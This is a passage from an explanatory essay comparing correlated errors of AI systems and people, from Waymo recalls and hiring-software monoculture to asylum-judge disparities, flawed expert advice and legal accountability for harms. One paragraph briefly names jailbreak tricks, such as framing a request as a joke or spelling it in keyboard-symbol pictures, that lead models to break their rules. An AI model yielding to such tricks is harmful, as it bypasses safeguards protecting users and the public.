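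The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but a person's wrong answer is a different fault from the one Waymo described in its recall. Atlanta's count of nine violations starts in May 2025, so some may also predate the August release. Treating every violation as the result of one fault would therefore overstate how correlated the errors are.

These counts also don't show whether Waymo's cars handle school buses worse than human drivers do. Waymo said human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, and nobody can turn either count into an error rate without knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

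### Waymo's cars in a power cut

In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. The lack of signals confused Waymo's cars, which froze and blocked other vehicles, according to Lung and Carlson (2026) in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* One event gave many copies the same problem within minutes. Lung and Carlson don't say how many cars froze, so the size of the cluster is hard to judge.

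On an ordinary day, a driverless car rarely meets a traffic light that has lost power. If a fleet's cars stalled at such lights 100 times a year, at scattered times and places, other drivers could usually steer around the stalled car, and staff could deal with it before the next one stalled. If all 100 stalls happened in one evening, the cars could block whole streets, including the routes staff would need to reach them. Cars that ask remote employees for help might also have to wait if they all asked at once.

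An average per mile can hide this risk. Waymo's crash record is much better than that of human drivers, but it leaves out stalled cars that nobody hits, and those can still delay an ambulance. A record from years without a city-wide power cut would also be little help in predicting how the fleet would perform during one.

### The same person, rejected again and again

Errors can cluster on one person even when they happen at different times. Suppose three firms each screen job applications with a program that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, and every applicant applies to all three. If the firms use different programs whose errors are independent, 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If the firms use the same program and it always gives an applicant the same answer, 20% are. Good applicants average 0.6 wrongful rejections either way, but a third rejection may do much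 more harm than the first.

This is one worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms with shared parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, note that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on the hiring-software vendor HireVue. They measure repeated failure with a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

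If the systems failed independently, the value would be 1 on average. In the example above, the shared program has a value of 0.20 / 0.008, or 25. Inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance, so dividing by the product separates the tendency to fail the same people from the systems' overall accuracy.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared parts raise this ratio. On three datasets used to study fairness, models with the same training data failed the same individuals more often. The results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The method of adaptation mattered a good deal, and training only a small final layer led to more repeated failures than adjusting the whole model. So products that share a foundation model don't necessarily share its mistakes to the same degree.

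Commercial products show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine systems from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, covering 1.7 million pieces of text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022. In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people the other systems already classified correctly.

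However, this doesn't prove that shared parts caused the failures. Suppose half of all voice recordings are clear and never cause errors, while the other half are noisy and cause errors 20% of the time. Two systems with nothing in common would each fail on 10% of recordings. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of recordings, but they would both fail on 2% because noisy recordings are harder for both systems. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments with training data are better evidence about the cause because they varied what the models shared.

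The Stanford study also compared three AI systems with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The systems succeeded or failed together more often than expected on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists' results showed no such difference by skin tone, so the difficulty of the images may not fully explain the pattern, although two doctors are too few to represent the profession.

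One reason that models with the same training data fail the same people is that the data may leave those people out. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a small group of qualified people whom a model can recognise only if it has seen an example. If the group makes up a share *g* of the population, a random sample of *n* people misses it entirely with probability

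$$(1-g)^n$$

If a group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group. Every model trained on that sample could then reject all of the group's members. Training another model on the same sample wouldn't help, but enlarging the sample to 5,000 would cut the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

Other errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers that a model starts with. Cohen and colleagues show that repeated training on the same data can then produce models that make different mistakes. Under certain conditions, the chance that all of them fail a given person falls exponentially with the number of models. A vendor could therefore spare some applicants from repeated rejection by giving each employer a different version, but this would not help applicants whom the data left out.

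### Does a shared algorithm shut more people out?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is mistaken, at least for hiring. A firm that loses its first choice to another firm hires the next candidate on its list. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the firms share one ranking or use 90 different ones. In the example of the screening program, more people are rejected everywhere under monoculture only because the example lets the number of successful applicants change.

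Monoculture could still leave out different people than separate algorithms would, and they might all belong to one social group. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the people left out could all belong to one group under either system. Separate algorithms can leave someone without a job even if none of them ranks her last. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates in the order A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. If each hires its favourite, B is left out although both ranked her second.

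If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm would be more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole group. If none did, only separate algorithms could exclude a whole group by accident. Hedden and Raghavan don't think either assumption is clearly more realistic. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all the results come from one ranking.

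Their argument works well when the number of places is fixed, as with jobs, university admissions and, roughly, loans. It doesn't carry over to tasks where everyone could succeed. If every voice assistant misunderstands a man with a stammer, nobody else is understood in his place. If three programs all miss a patient's cancer, she loses the benefit of a second and third opinion, and no other patient gains a diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, and those are two of the fields where repeated errors could do the most harm.

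### Two firms and one algorithm

Sharing one algorithm can also make decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with a model of two firms, each hiring one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The two staffs make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

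Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under a standard model of ranking errors, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, a firm can expect its new employee to be worth:

| | Rival uses staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
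|---|---|---|
| Firm uses staff | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

The firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both use it and each gets $123,600. Each would have got $124,100 if both had relied on their staff.

The loss arises because a shared ranking gives each candidate only one chance to be noticed. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas if one firm's staff make that mistake, the other firm's staff may still spot her. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when each relies on its own staff. Unlike the failures in the school-bus and power-cut cases, this loss can occur without anything breaking down.

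The loss is also small, at less than half a percent. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%, both firms would do better with it than with their staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for any level of human accuracy (given two conditions on how ranking errors behave), but they don't show that it occurs with real hiring software. Hedden and Raghavan describe the gap as modest and cite a related result that firms free to choose their own methods always get at least half of the best achievable value. This guarantee is weak, but Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller in most cases.

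### Can combining algorithms recover the lost information?

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than exclusion. Many independent rankings together contain more information about the candidates than a single ranking does. Separate systems may also learn more over time. Suppose a good new restaurant happens to disappoint its first few customers. A single system that everyone follows may stop recommending it and so never correct the mistake. If ten systems learn separately, one will probably get better early results and keep recommending the restaurant.

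They prove a version of this for a simple case in which people always choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. Over a long enough period, a shared system is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better. The problem should be less severe in practice, because large platforms deliberately try out some uncertain options and people don't always follow recommendations.

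One remedy is to combine many algorithms into a single one. If *k* estimates each have an error with variance $s^2$, and any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{s^2}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]$$

If the errors are independent, an average of 25 estimates has a standard deviation one-fifth as large as a single estimate's. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, an algorithm that combined the information used by separate algorithms chose the best employees. The separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse than either. So using one algorithm everywhere isn't itself the problem if that algorithm draws on all the information the separate ones would have used.

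Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. To combine the judgement of every hiring manager in a market, someone would have to ask them all about each candidate, which defeats the purpose of the software. Models with independent errors are also hard to find, even among those from competing companies.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with already known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.77. It was almost the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the standard deviation of the error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

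However, the 0.77 correlation exaggerates how far the models share blind spots. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models face the same outcome, so surprises push their errors in the same direction. If two forecasters' answers vary independently around 50% by about ten percentage points, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 even though they share no misconception. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research and may use a different measure. The models are also fairly old, and newer ones may share more or fewer of their errors.

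Shared errors do damage only if people act on them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but no more than they would have if both were just getting closer to the truth. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to defer to the models.

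## Are human errors independent of one another?

Only some human errors are independent of one another. People who judge the same case separately often reach very different answers, so a second person can catch the first person's mistake. But members of a profession learn from the same books and courses, and a false belief they pick up there can last for decades because the people who might correct it believe it too.

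### How far people disagree

While consulting for a large insurance company, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked many of its underwriters, who price policies, to put dollar values on the same realistic cases. He recalls in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that the company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. It was 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out.

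Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by 55%, since the $7,200 gap is 55% of their average. Kahneman argues, as Insurance Thought Leadership reports, that the insurer has made two mistakes that don't cancel out. The low quote may win business that loses money, and the high one may send a good customer to a competitor.

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their book of that name. Next Big Idea Club's summary, *Noise*, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

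*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 US immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Differences between their cases can't explain much of this gap. TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* explains that each court assigns its cases at random, so judges in the same court should see about the same mix.

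Nobody knows which applicants truly qualified, but the two grant rates still put a lower limit on the number of mistakes. If both judges had heard the same 100 typical cases, one would have granted 5 and the other 88, so they would have disagreed about at least 83. If every case has one right answer, one of the judges was wrong each time they disagreed. That makes at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions, or 41.5%. In general, if two people disagree on a share *d* of yes-or-no cases, their average error rate is at least

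$$\frac{d}{2}$$

The true rate may be much higher, because two people who agree can both be wrong.

These two judges were extreme, but half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50% of that average. An applicant's chances also depended on the judge's gender and previous work, so some judges probably leaned the same way for the same reasons. Ten years later, CGRS's *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* (2017) described the problem as continuing.

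### What a second opinion can catch

When judges' mistakes are unrelated, a refugee whom one judge wrongly refuses has a good chance of winning before another. But if both judges hold the same false belief about the country the refugee fled, an appeal may be as useless as applying to a second firm that uses the same hiring software.

Also, a second opinion can catch an error only if someone gets one. An insurance customer usually gets one quote from a company, so neither the customer nor the company learns what another of its underwriters would have charged. This may be why the executives' guess about how much underwriters differ was so far off. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training for asylum judges and more independent appeals.

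Disagreement among judges is unjust even if they are right on average. Two Colombians with equally good asylum claims can get opposite answers because a clerk sent their files to different judges, and the one who loses may face death at home. But making judges agree isn't enough to make them fair. If every judge in Miami copied the one who granted 5% of claims, the disagreement would disappear, but many more refugees would probably lose, and a second hearing in the same court wouldn't help them.

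### When a whole profession is wrong

For decades, many experts told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, a position that greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexpected and unexplained death of a baby. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues traced the advice through 83 books and pamphlets available in the UK. One text recommended the front position in 1943, and a substantial share did so from 1954 to 1988.

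In 1955, Benjamin Spock's bestselling *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs, and in 1956 it recommended the front. Spock later argued that a baby on its back is more likely to choke on vomit and may flatten the side of its head. Many other authors repeated these arguments. Spock was right that sleeping on the front gives babies rounder heads, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that sleeping on the back makes choking more likely.

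By 1970, two studies had compared babies who died of SIDS with healthy babies. Taken together, they suggested that sleeping on the front rather than the back roughly tripled the odds of death. The estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47), but it was a good reason to investigate further. Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and no other study of sleeping position appeared until 1986.

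When health campaigns in the early 1990s told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts, SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimated the toll of the earlier bad advice by assuming that, without it, the rate in England and Wales since 1974 would have been 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births, as it was in the year after the British campaign. That gives 11,000 extra deaths by 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They put the number in the US, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more. They call the British estimate crude, and they did attribute the whole difference in rates to the advice. Still, SIDS fell so fast after the campaigns that the true number must have been large.

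The popularity of the advice also made its harm harder to detect. Parents who followed expert advice tended to have babies at lower risk for other reasons. Suppose front sleeping triples a baby's risk, and the starting risk is 1 in 1,000 for babies whose parents follow advice and 2 in 1,000 for the rest:

| Experts recommend | Deaths per 1,000, parents who follow | Deaths per 1,000, parents who don't | Front sleeping seems to multiply risk by |
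|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Back | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The real studies showed a similar pattern. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds of SIDS were 2.95 times as high for front sleepers as for back sleepers. In later studies, they were 6.91 times as high for front sleepers. Gilbert and colleagues think this effect probably explains much of the difference, although parents whose babies had died may also have misreported a position they now knew to be dangerous.

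FBI forensic examiners also shared an error when they compared hairs under a microscope and testified about whether a hair from a crime scene could be the defendant's. Hairs aren't distinctive enough to identify one person this way (Wisconsin Watch, 2017), but examiners often stated or implied that they were. Others gave the comparison a statistical weight, though nobody knew how common any type of hair was.

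NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint statement by an association of defence lawyers, the FBI, the Justice Department and the Innocence Project, reports the results of a review of about 500 cases from before 2000. Examiners testified against the defendant in 268 trials and made false or unsupported statements in 257 of them (96%). Of the 28 examiners, 26 made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants were sentenced to death, and there were errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the defendants had been executed by the time of the statement. Some of them may have been guilty, since juries usually hear other evidence too.

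The FBI helped spread the mistake by training several hundred state and local hair examiners over 25 years, in two-week courses that included some of the same flawed language. If a defendant hired a second examiner, that examiner might have taken the same course. DNA testing, which works in a completely different way, exposed the problem. Of the 329 convictions that DNA evidence had overturned by 2015, 74 involved faulty hair evidence.

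Opioid prescribing in the US involved both a shared error by doctors and wrongdoing by a drug company. From the 1990s, many doctors came to believe that patients who took opioids for pain rarely became addicted, partly because drug companies told them so. A company behind the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 to misrepresenting the risk. It is hard to estimate how much harm the doctors' error caused, because many of the people who later died of overdoses had taken heroin or illegally made fentanyl.

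Examples like these can't show how often members of a profession make the same mistake. Vinay Prasad and other medical researchers have listed many established treatments that later trials contradicted. But researchers have more reason to test a treatment they already doubt, so treatments may fail more often in these trials than they would across medicine as a whole.

### 164 research teams and one AI model

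Finance offers an unusually direct comparison of how much estimates vary among people and among runs of an AI system. In the #fincap project, 164 research teams received the same record of 720 million trades in European stock-index futures and estimated six yearly trends. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 158 separate runs. Because the data were confidential, the model wrote code from a description of them, and the researchers ran the code on their own computers.

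The table gives the median estimate for each trend, in per cent a year, and the width of the range that contains the middle 80% of estimates, in percentage points:

| Trend | Human median | AI median | Human range | AI range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realized spread (a measure of trading costs) | 0.0 | −0.2 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
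| Clients' realized spread | 0.1 | −0.8 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Share of client trades made by market order | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

By this measure, the AI results were less scattered than the human ones on five of the six questions. On the other question, they were nearly 50 times more scattered, even though it was among the easiest, since the data already label the market orders. The difference is less clear for the middle half of the estimates, whose range was narrower for AI on three questions, equal on one and wider on two.

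The AI runs were much more alike in how they did the analysis. If a share $w_k$ of analysts choose option *k*, two analysts picked at random make the same choice with probability

$$\sum_k w_k^2$$

For the question about market efficiency, the shares that Huang and colleagues report give these probabilities:

| Choice | Two human teams agree | Two AI runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Which statistical model to use | 47% | about 100% |
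| What to do with extreme values | 50% | about 100% |
| Whether to drop the start and end of the trading day | 64% | about 100% |
| Whether to use daily, monthly or yearly figures | 36% | 62% |

A shared choice isn't necessarily a shared mistake. Nobody knows the right answers to the six questions, so Huang and colleagues define an AI "error" as a systematic departure from the human results, and they accept that some departures may be improvements. One probable improvement is that the AI runs never measured the trend in market efficiency by averaging relative changes, as most human teams did. That method can produce badly biased estimates when the figures are daily. When Huang and colleagues recalculated each team's result from its main choices, some human estimates came out below −100,000% a year.

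The AI runs also shared a habit that could be dangerous. None of them removed or limited extreme values before analysing market efficiency, whereas about a third of human teams did. If a recording fault had put a few absurd prices into the data, every AI run would have been exposed to the error, but not every human team.

We should expect the least variety when a single model is run 158 times. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made similar choices, but they come from the same company. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave a similar task, with data on a US stock fund, to 150 agents running two of Anthropic's models. These agents could explore the data themselves. To test whether trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of nearly 5%. The two models also tended to choose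 different methods. To measure market efficiency, every agent running Opus 4.6 used one statistic, while 87% of those running Sonnet 4.6 used another.

Using more than one model can therefore restore some of the variety that copies lack. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that AI analysts can reproduce a diversity of analysis similar to that of human teams. If so, GPT-5.2's narrow choices aren't a fixed property of AI.

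Gao and Xiao also tested whether feedback would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Written criticism from other AI agents left the spread about the same. On some questions, showing each agent the five highest-rated papers cut the spread by 80% to 99% among agents using the same kinds of measure, but on two others it increased the spread. Of the 87 agents that had used Sonnet's usual measure of efficiency, 62 switched to the one in the top papers. The agents seem to have imitated those papers, and imitation would have narrowed the spread just as much if the papers had been wrong.

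In the human project, the spread fell by 47% over four stages of feedback. The human teams also saw the best papers, so the drop isn't evidence that people respond better to criticism than AI does. AI second opinions are far cheaper, so a user can afford many of them even if each adds little. Gao and Xiao's 450 runs cost $1,558 in total, while the human project took an estimated 27 years of work.

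### Are AI errors harder to anticipate?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors differ from human errors more in how weird they are than in how common or severe they are. People usually make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge or when they are tired, and someone who can't do calculus will often admit it. A language model's errors, they argue, occur at seemingly random points and are stated as confidently as its correct answers. Even after a model explains what makes a product profitable, a company can't be sure it won't make a mistake about what money is. Safeguards designed for people, such as rotating casino dealers before they get tired, may therefore work poorly for AI.

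People are good at predicting slips from tiredness or inexperience, but much worse at predicting that a confident expert has learned something false. The insurance executives, after years of working with underwriters, expected the underwriters' judgments to differ by 10%, but the actual difference was 55%. The FBI examiners didn't say "I don't know" when they testified, and baby-book writers gave confident reasons for their advice.

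The more random AI errors are, the less reason there is to worry that all copies of a model share them. Random errors are also fairly easy to catch, because a model that makes one will probably give a different answer next time. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words. Repetition won't catch an error that every run makes, but such an error is easy to predict once somebody has found it.

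The finance experiments, which came after Schneier and Sanders's essay, suggest that at least some AI behaviour is very regular. Anyone who had seen ten of GPT-5.2's analyses of market efficiency could have guessed which statistical model the next would use. But neither experiment was designed to test the essay's claim, and choosing a statistical method is a small part of what language models do.

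Other evidence also suggests that machines fail in unfamiliar ways. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses partly because the software had classed the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, a mistake a human driver would be unlikely to make. In the NOHARM study, doctors and AI models seemed to make partly different mistakes on the same patients. This can be useful, because a radiologist and a program that miss different cancers will find more together than two radiologists who miss the same ones.

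Schneier and Sanders themselves point out similarities between models and people. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, just as they alter people's answers in opinion polls. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, also work on people. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard symbols, don't work on people.

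How well a safeguard against human error works on AI depends mostly on what it checks. Nurses who count the instruments after an operation will notice a missing one whether a surgeon or a robot left it in the patient. Double-entry bookkeeping catches many wrong sums no matter who did them. But a manager who reviews work only when an employee seems unsure will miss the mistakes of a model that never seems unsure. She may also learn less about a model's other abilities from a short exam than she would about a person's.

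People and AI systems both make correlated errors, though to different degrees. Two human teams chose the same statistical model 47% of the time, while two AI runs did so almost every time. But 26 of 28 FBI examiners shared an error, which is close to what we might expect from copies of one program. The strangeness of AI errors is closer to a difference in kind, though people may find them less strange as they gain experience with each AI model.

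One advantage of human professions is that somebody usually dissents, whereas copies of a model may all give the same answer unless someone consults a different model. In 1953, for example, one author warned that babies should never sleep on their fronts because they might suffocate. But a dissenter helps only if others listen, and books went on recommending the front position for another 35 years.

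## Who answers for an error made by a person, and who for one made by an AI system?

In medicine and the courts, people who harm someone by mistake are rarely sued or otherwise penalized. When an AI system makes the mistake, it can be harder to find a person who deserves the blame but is often easier to find a company that can pay. Whether the victim learns what went wrong depends largely on who holds the system's records.

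Accountability has at least four functions. Suppose a surgeon leaves a clamp inside a patient. The patient may get money for a second operation (compensation), and the hospital may start counting its instruments because such mistakes are expensive (deterrence). The patient may learn from an investigation how it happened (explanation), and someone may judge the surgeon careless (blame). Any of these can happen without the others. If an insurer pays the patient on condition that nobody discusses the case, she gets compensation but no explanation.

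### How often do people answer for their errors?

The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, the review of New York hospital records behind the Institute of Medicine's figure of 98,000 deaths. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) matched the records of 31,429 patients from 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers thought that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, eight of whom filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share who filed was 1.53%, or about one in 65.

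The statewide totals look less extreme, with 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for each claim. But as Localio and colleagues point out, most of the claims in their sample came from patients whose injuries did not meet the study's definition of negligence. If 1.53% of the 27,179 negligent injuries led to claims, they would account for only about 416 claims, or 12% of the total. According to *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, an article from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of 51 claims. Most negligent doctors therefore faced no claim, while many doctors who seemed to have done nothing wrong had to defend themselves.

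The records are more than 40 years old, and the reviewers may have misjudged some cases. Later evidence about patients who filed claims is more favorable to the system. David Studdert and colleagues reported in 2006 that patients received money in 73% of claims where an error had caused an injury and in 28% of claims where there was no error. But lawyers and administration cost 54 cents for every dollar that patients received.

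People harmed by a US court have even less chance of holding anyone to account, because they generally can't sue a judge over a ruling. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The girl was told she was having her appendix removed, and she learned the truth only after she married and could not conceive. Prosecutors have similar immunity for how they conduct a case, even if they knowingly use false testimony. The usual justification is that fear of lawsuits would distort their decisions and that appeals can correct mistakes, though an appeal that frees a prisoner doesn't compensate them for the years they lost.

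John Thompson spent 14 years on death row in Louisiana before an investigator found that prosecutors had withheld a blood test. A jury awarded him $14 million from the New Orleans district attorney's office, but the Supreme Court overturned the award in 2011 because he had not shown a pattern of similar violations. Most states now have laws to compensate people they wrongly imprisoned, but the amounts vary widely. In their 2020 report on exonerations, Gross and colleagues found that prosecutors were disciplined in only about 4% of the cases in which they had committed misconduct.

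The evidence on drivers is thin, because the US publishes no national count of how many face charges after killing someone. The Center for Investigative Reporting studied pedestrian deaths in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2007 to 2011 and found that about 60% of the 238 drivers who were at fault or suspected of a crime faced no criminal charges. The data are old and cover only one region, and prosecutors may have good reasons not to charge a driver over a moment's inattention. Insurance makes compensation more common on the roads than in hospitals, but many states require only about $25,000 of coverage for each injured person, and a few days in intensive care can cost more than that.

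### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which no person is responsible:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine changes with experience, so its maker can't fully predict or control what it does later.
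3. Its operator often can't either.
4. Some of its harms are therefore nobody's responsibility.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, or the commanding officer if the weapon's choices did not follow from her orders. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

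One reply is that people can answer for a risk without predicting each error. A company that releases a program that misreads one scan in 1,000 doesn't know which patients will be affected, but it knows that some will be. It decided whether to release the program, how much to test it and whether to watch for problems afterwards. If it made those decisions badly, it deserves blame in the same way as a bus company that barely trains its drivers.

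If the company did everything it reasonably could, there may be nobody to blame for the errors that remain. The same is true when a careful surgeon's hand slips. In both cases, the law can still make someone pay compensation. The gap is therefore mainly a problem for blame, and it is most serious in cases like Sparrow's. A court can convict a soldier who shoots prisoners, but there may be nobody to convict if a weapon kills them because of an unforeseen fault.

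Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that there are several gaps with different causes. Suppose a program wrongly cuts off a family's welfare benefit:

- There is a culpability gap if nobody did anything blameworthy enough to justify punishment.
- There is a moral accountability gap if the caseworker who followed the program can't explain her own decision to the family.
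- There is a public accountability gap if the agency can't explain the decision to a court or to parliament.
- There is an active responsibility gap if neither the engineers nor the officials thought it was their job to prevent such mistakes.

Better records might close the public accountability gap but do nothing about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole system, including its staff and procedures, so that it responds to human reasons and that someone involved understands both the technology and their own duties.

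All of these gaps in responsibility can occur without AI. Many authors advised parents in good faith to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and it is hard to say who should have answered for the resulting deaths. AI can widen such gaps by involving more companies and reasoning that is harder to understand, but we should compare it with the real world, where no one answers for some human mistakes.

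### Blaming the nearest person

Sometimes a person gets too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish drew the idea from case studies, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, so her work doesn't show how often people are blamed too much.

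In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the software was driving. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's weak safety procedures. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

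Herzberg's family settled with Uber within days, but the only person convicted was the woman whose job was to watch a machine that nearly always drove correctly. She made an error, but so did the people who designed the job, because people are bad at watching for rare failures.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

A Miami jury divided the responsibility differently. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. His car ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

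In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation was Tesla's third of about $129 million in total losses. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

In earlier cases, Tesla had often succeeded by blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts the Benavides case with the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides and Angulo had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

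Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and that in November Tesla was still urging a federal appeals court to vacate it. More than seven years after the crash, the amount Tesla owes is still in dispute.

The main argument on appeal is about deterrence. The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups, replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that McGee was pressing the accelerator, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It argues that punishing a company for adding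 one safety technology but not three more will discourage companies from adding any. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

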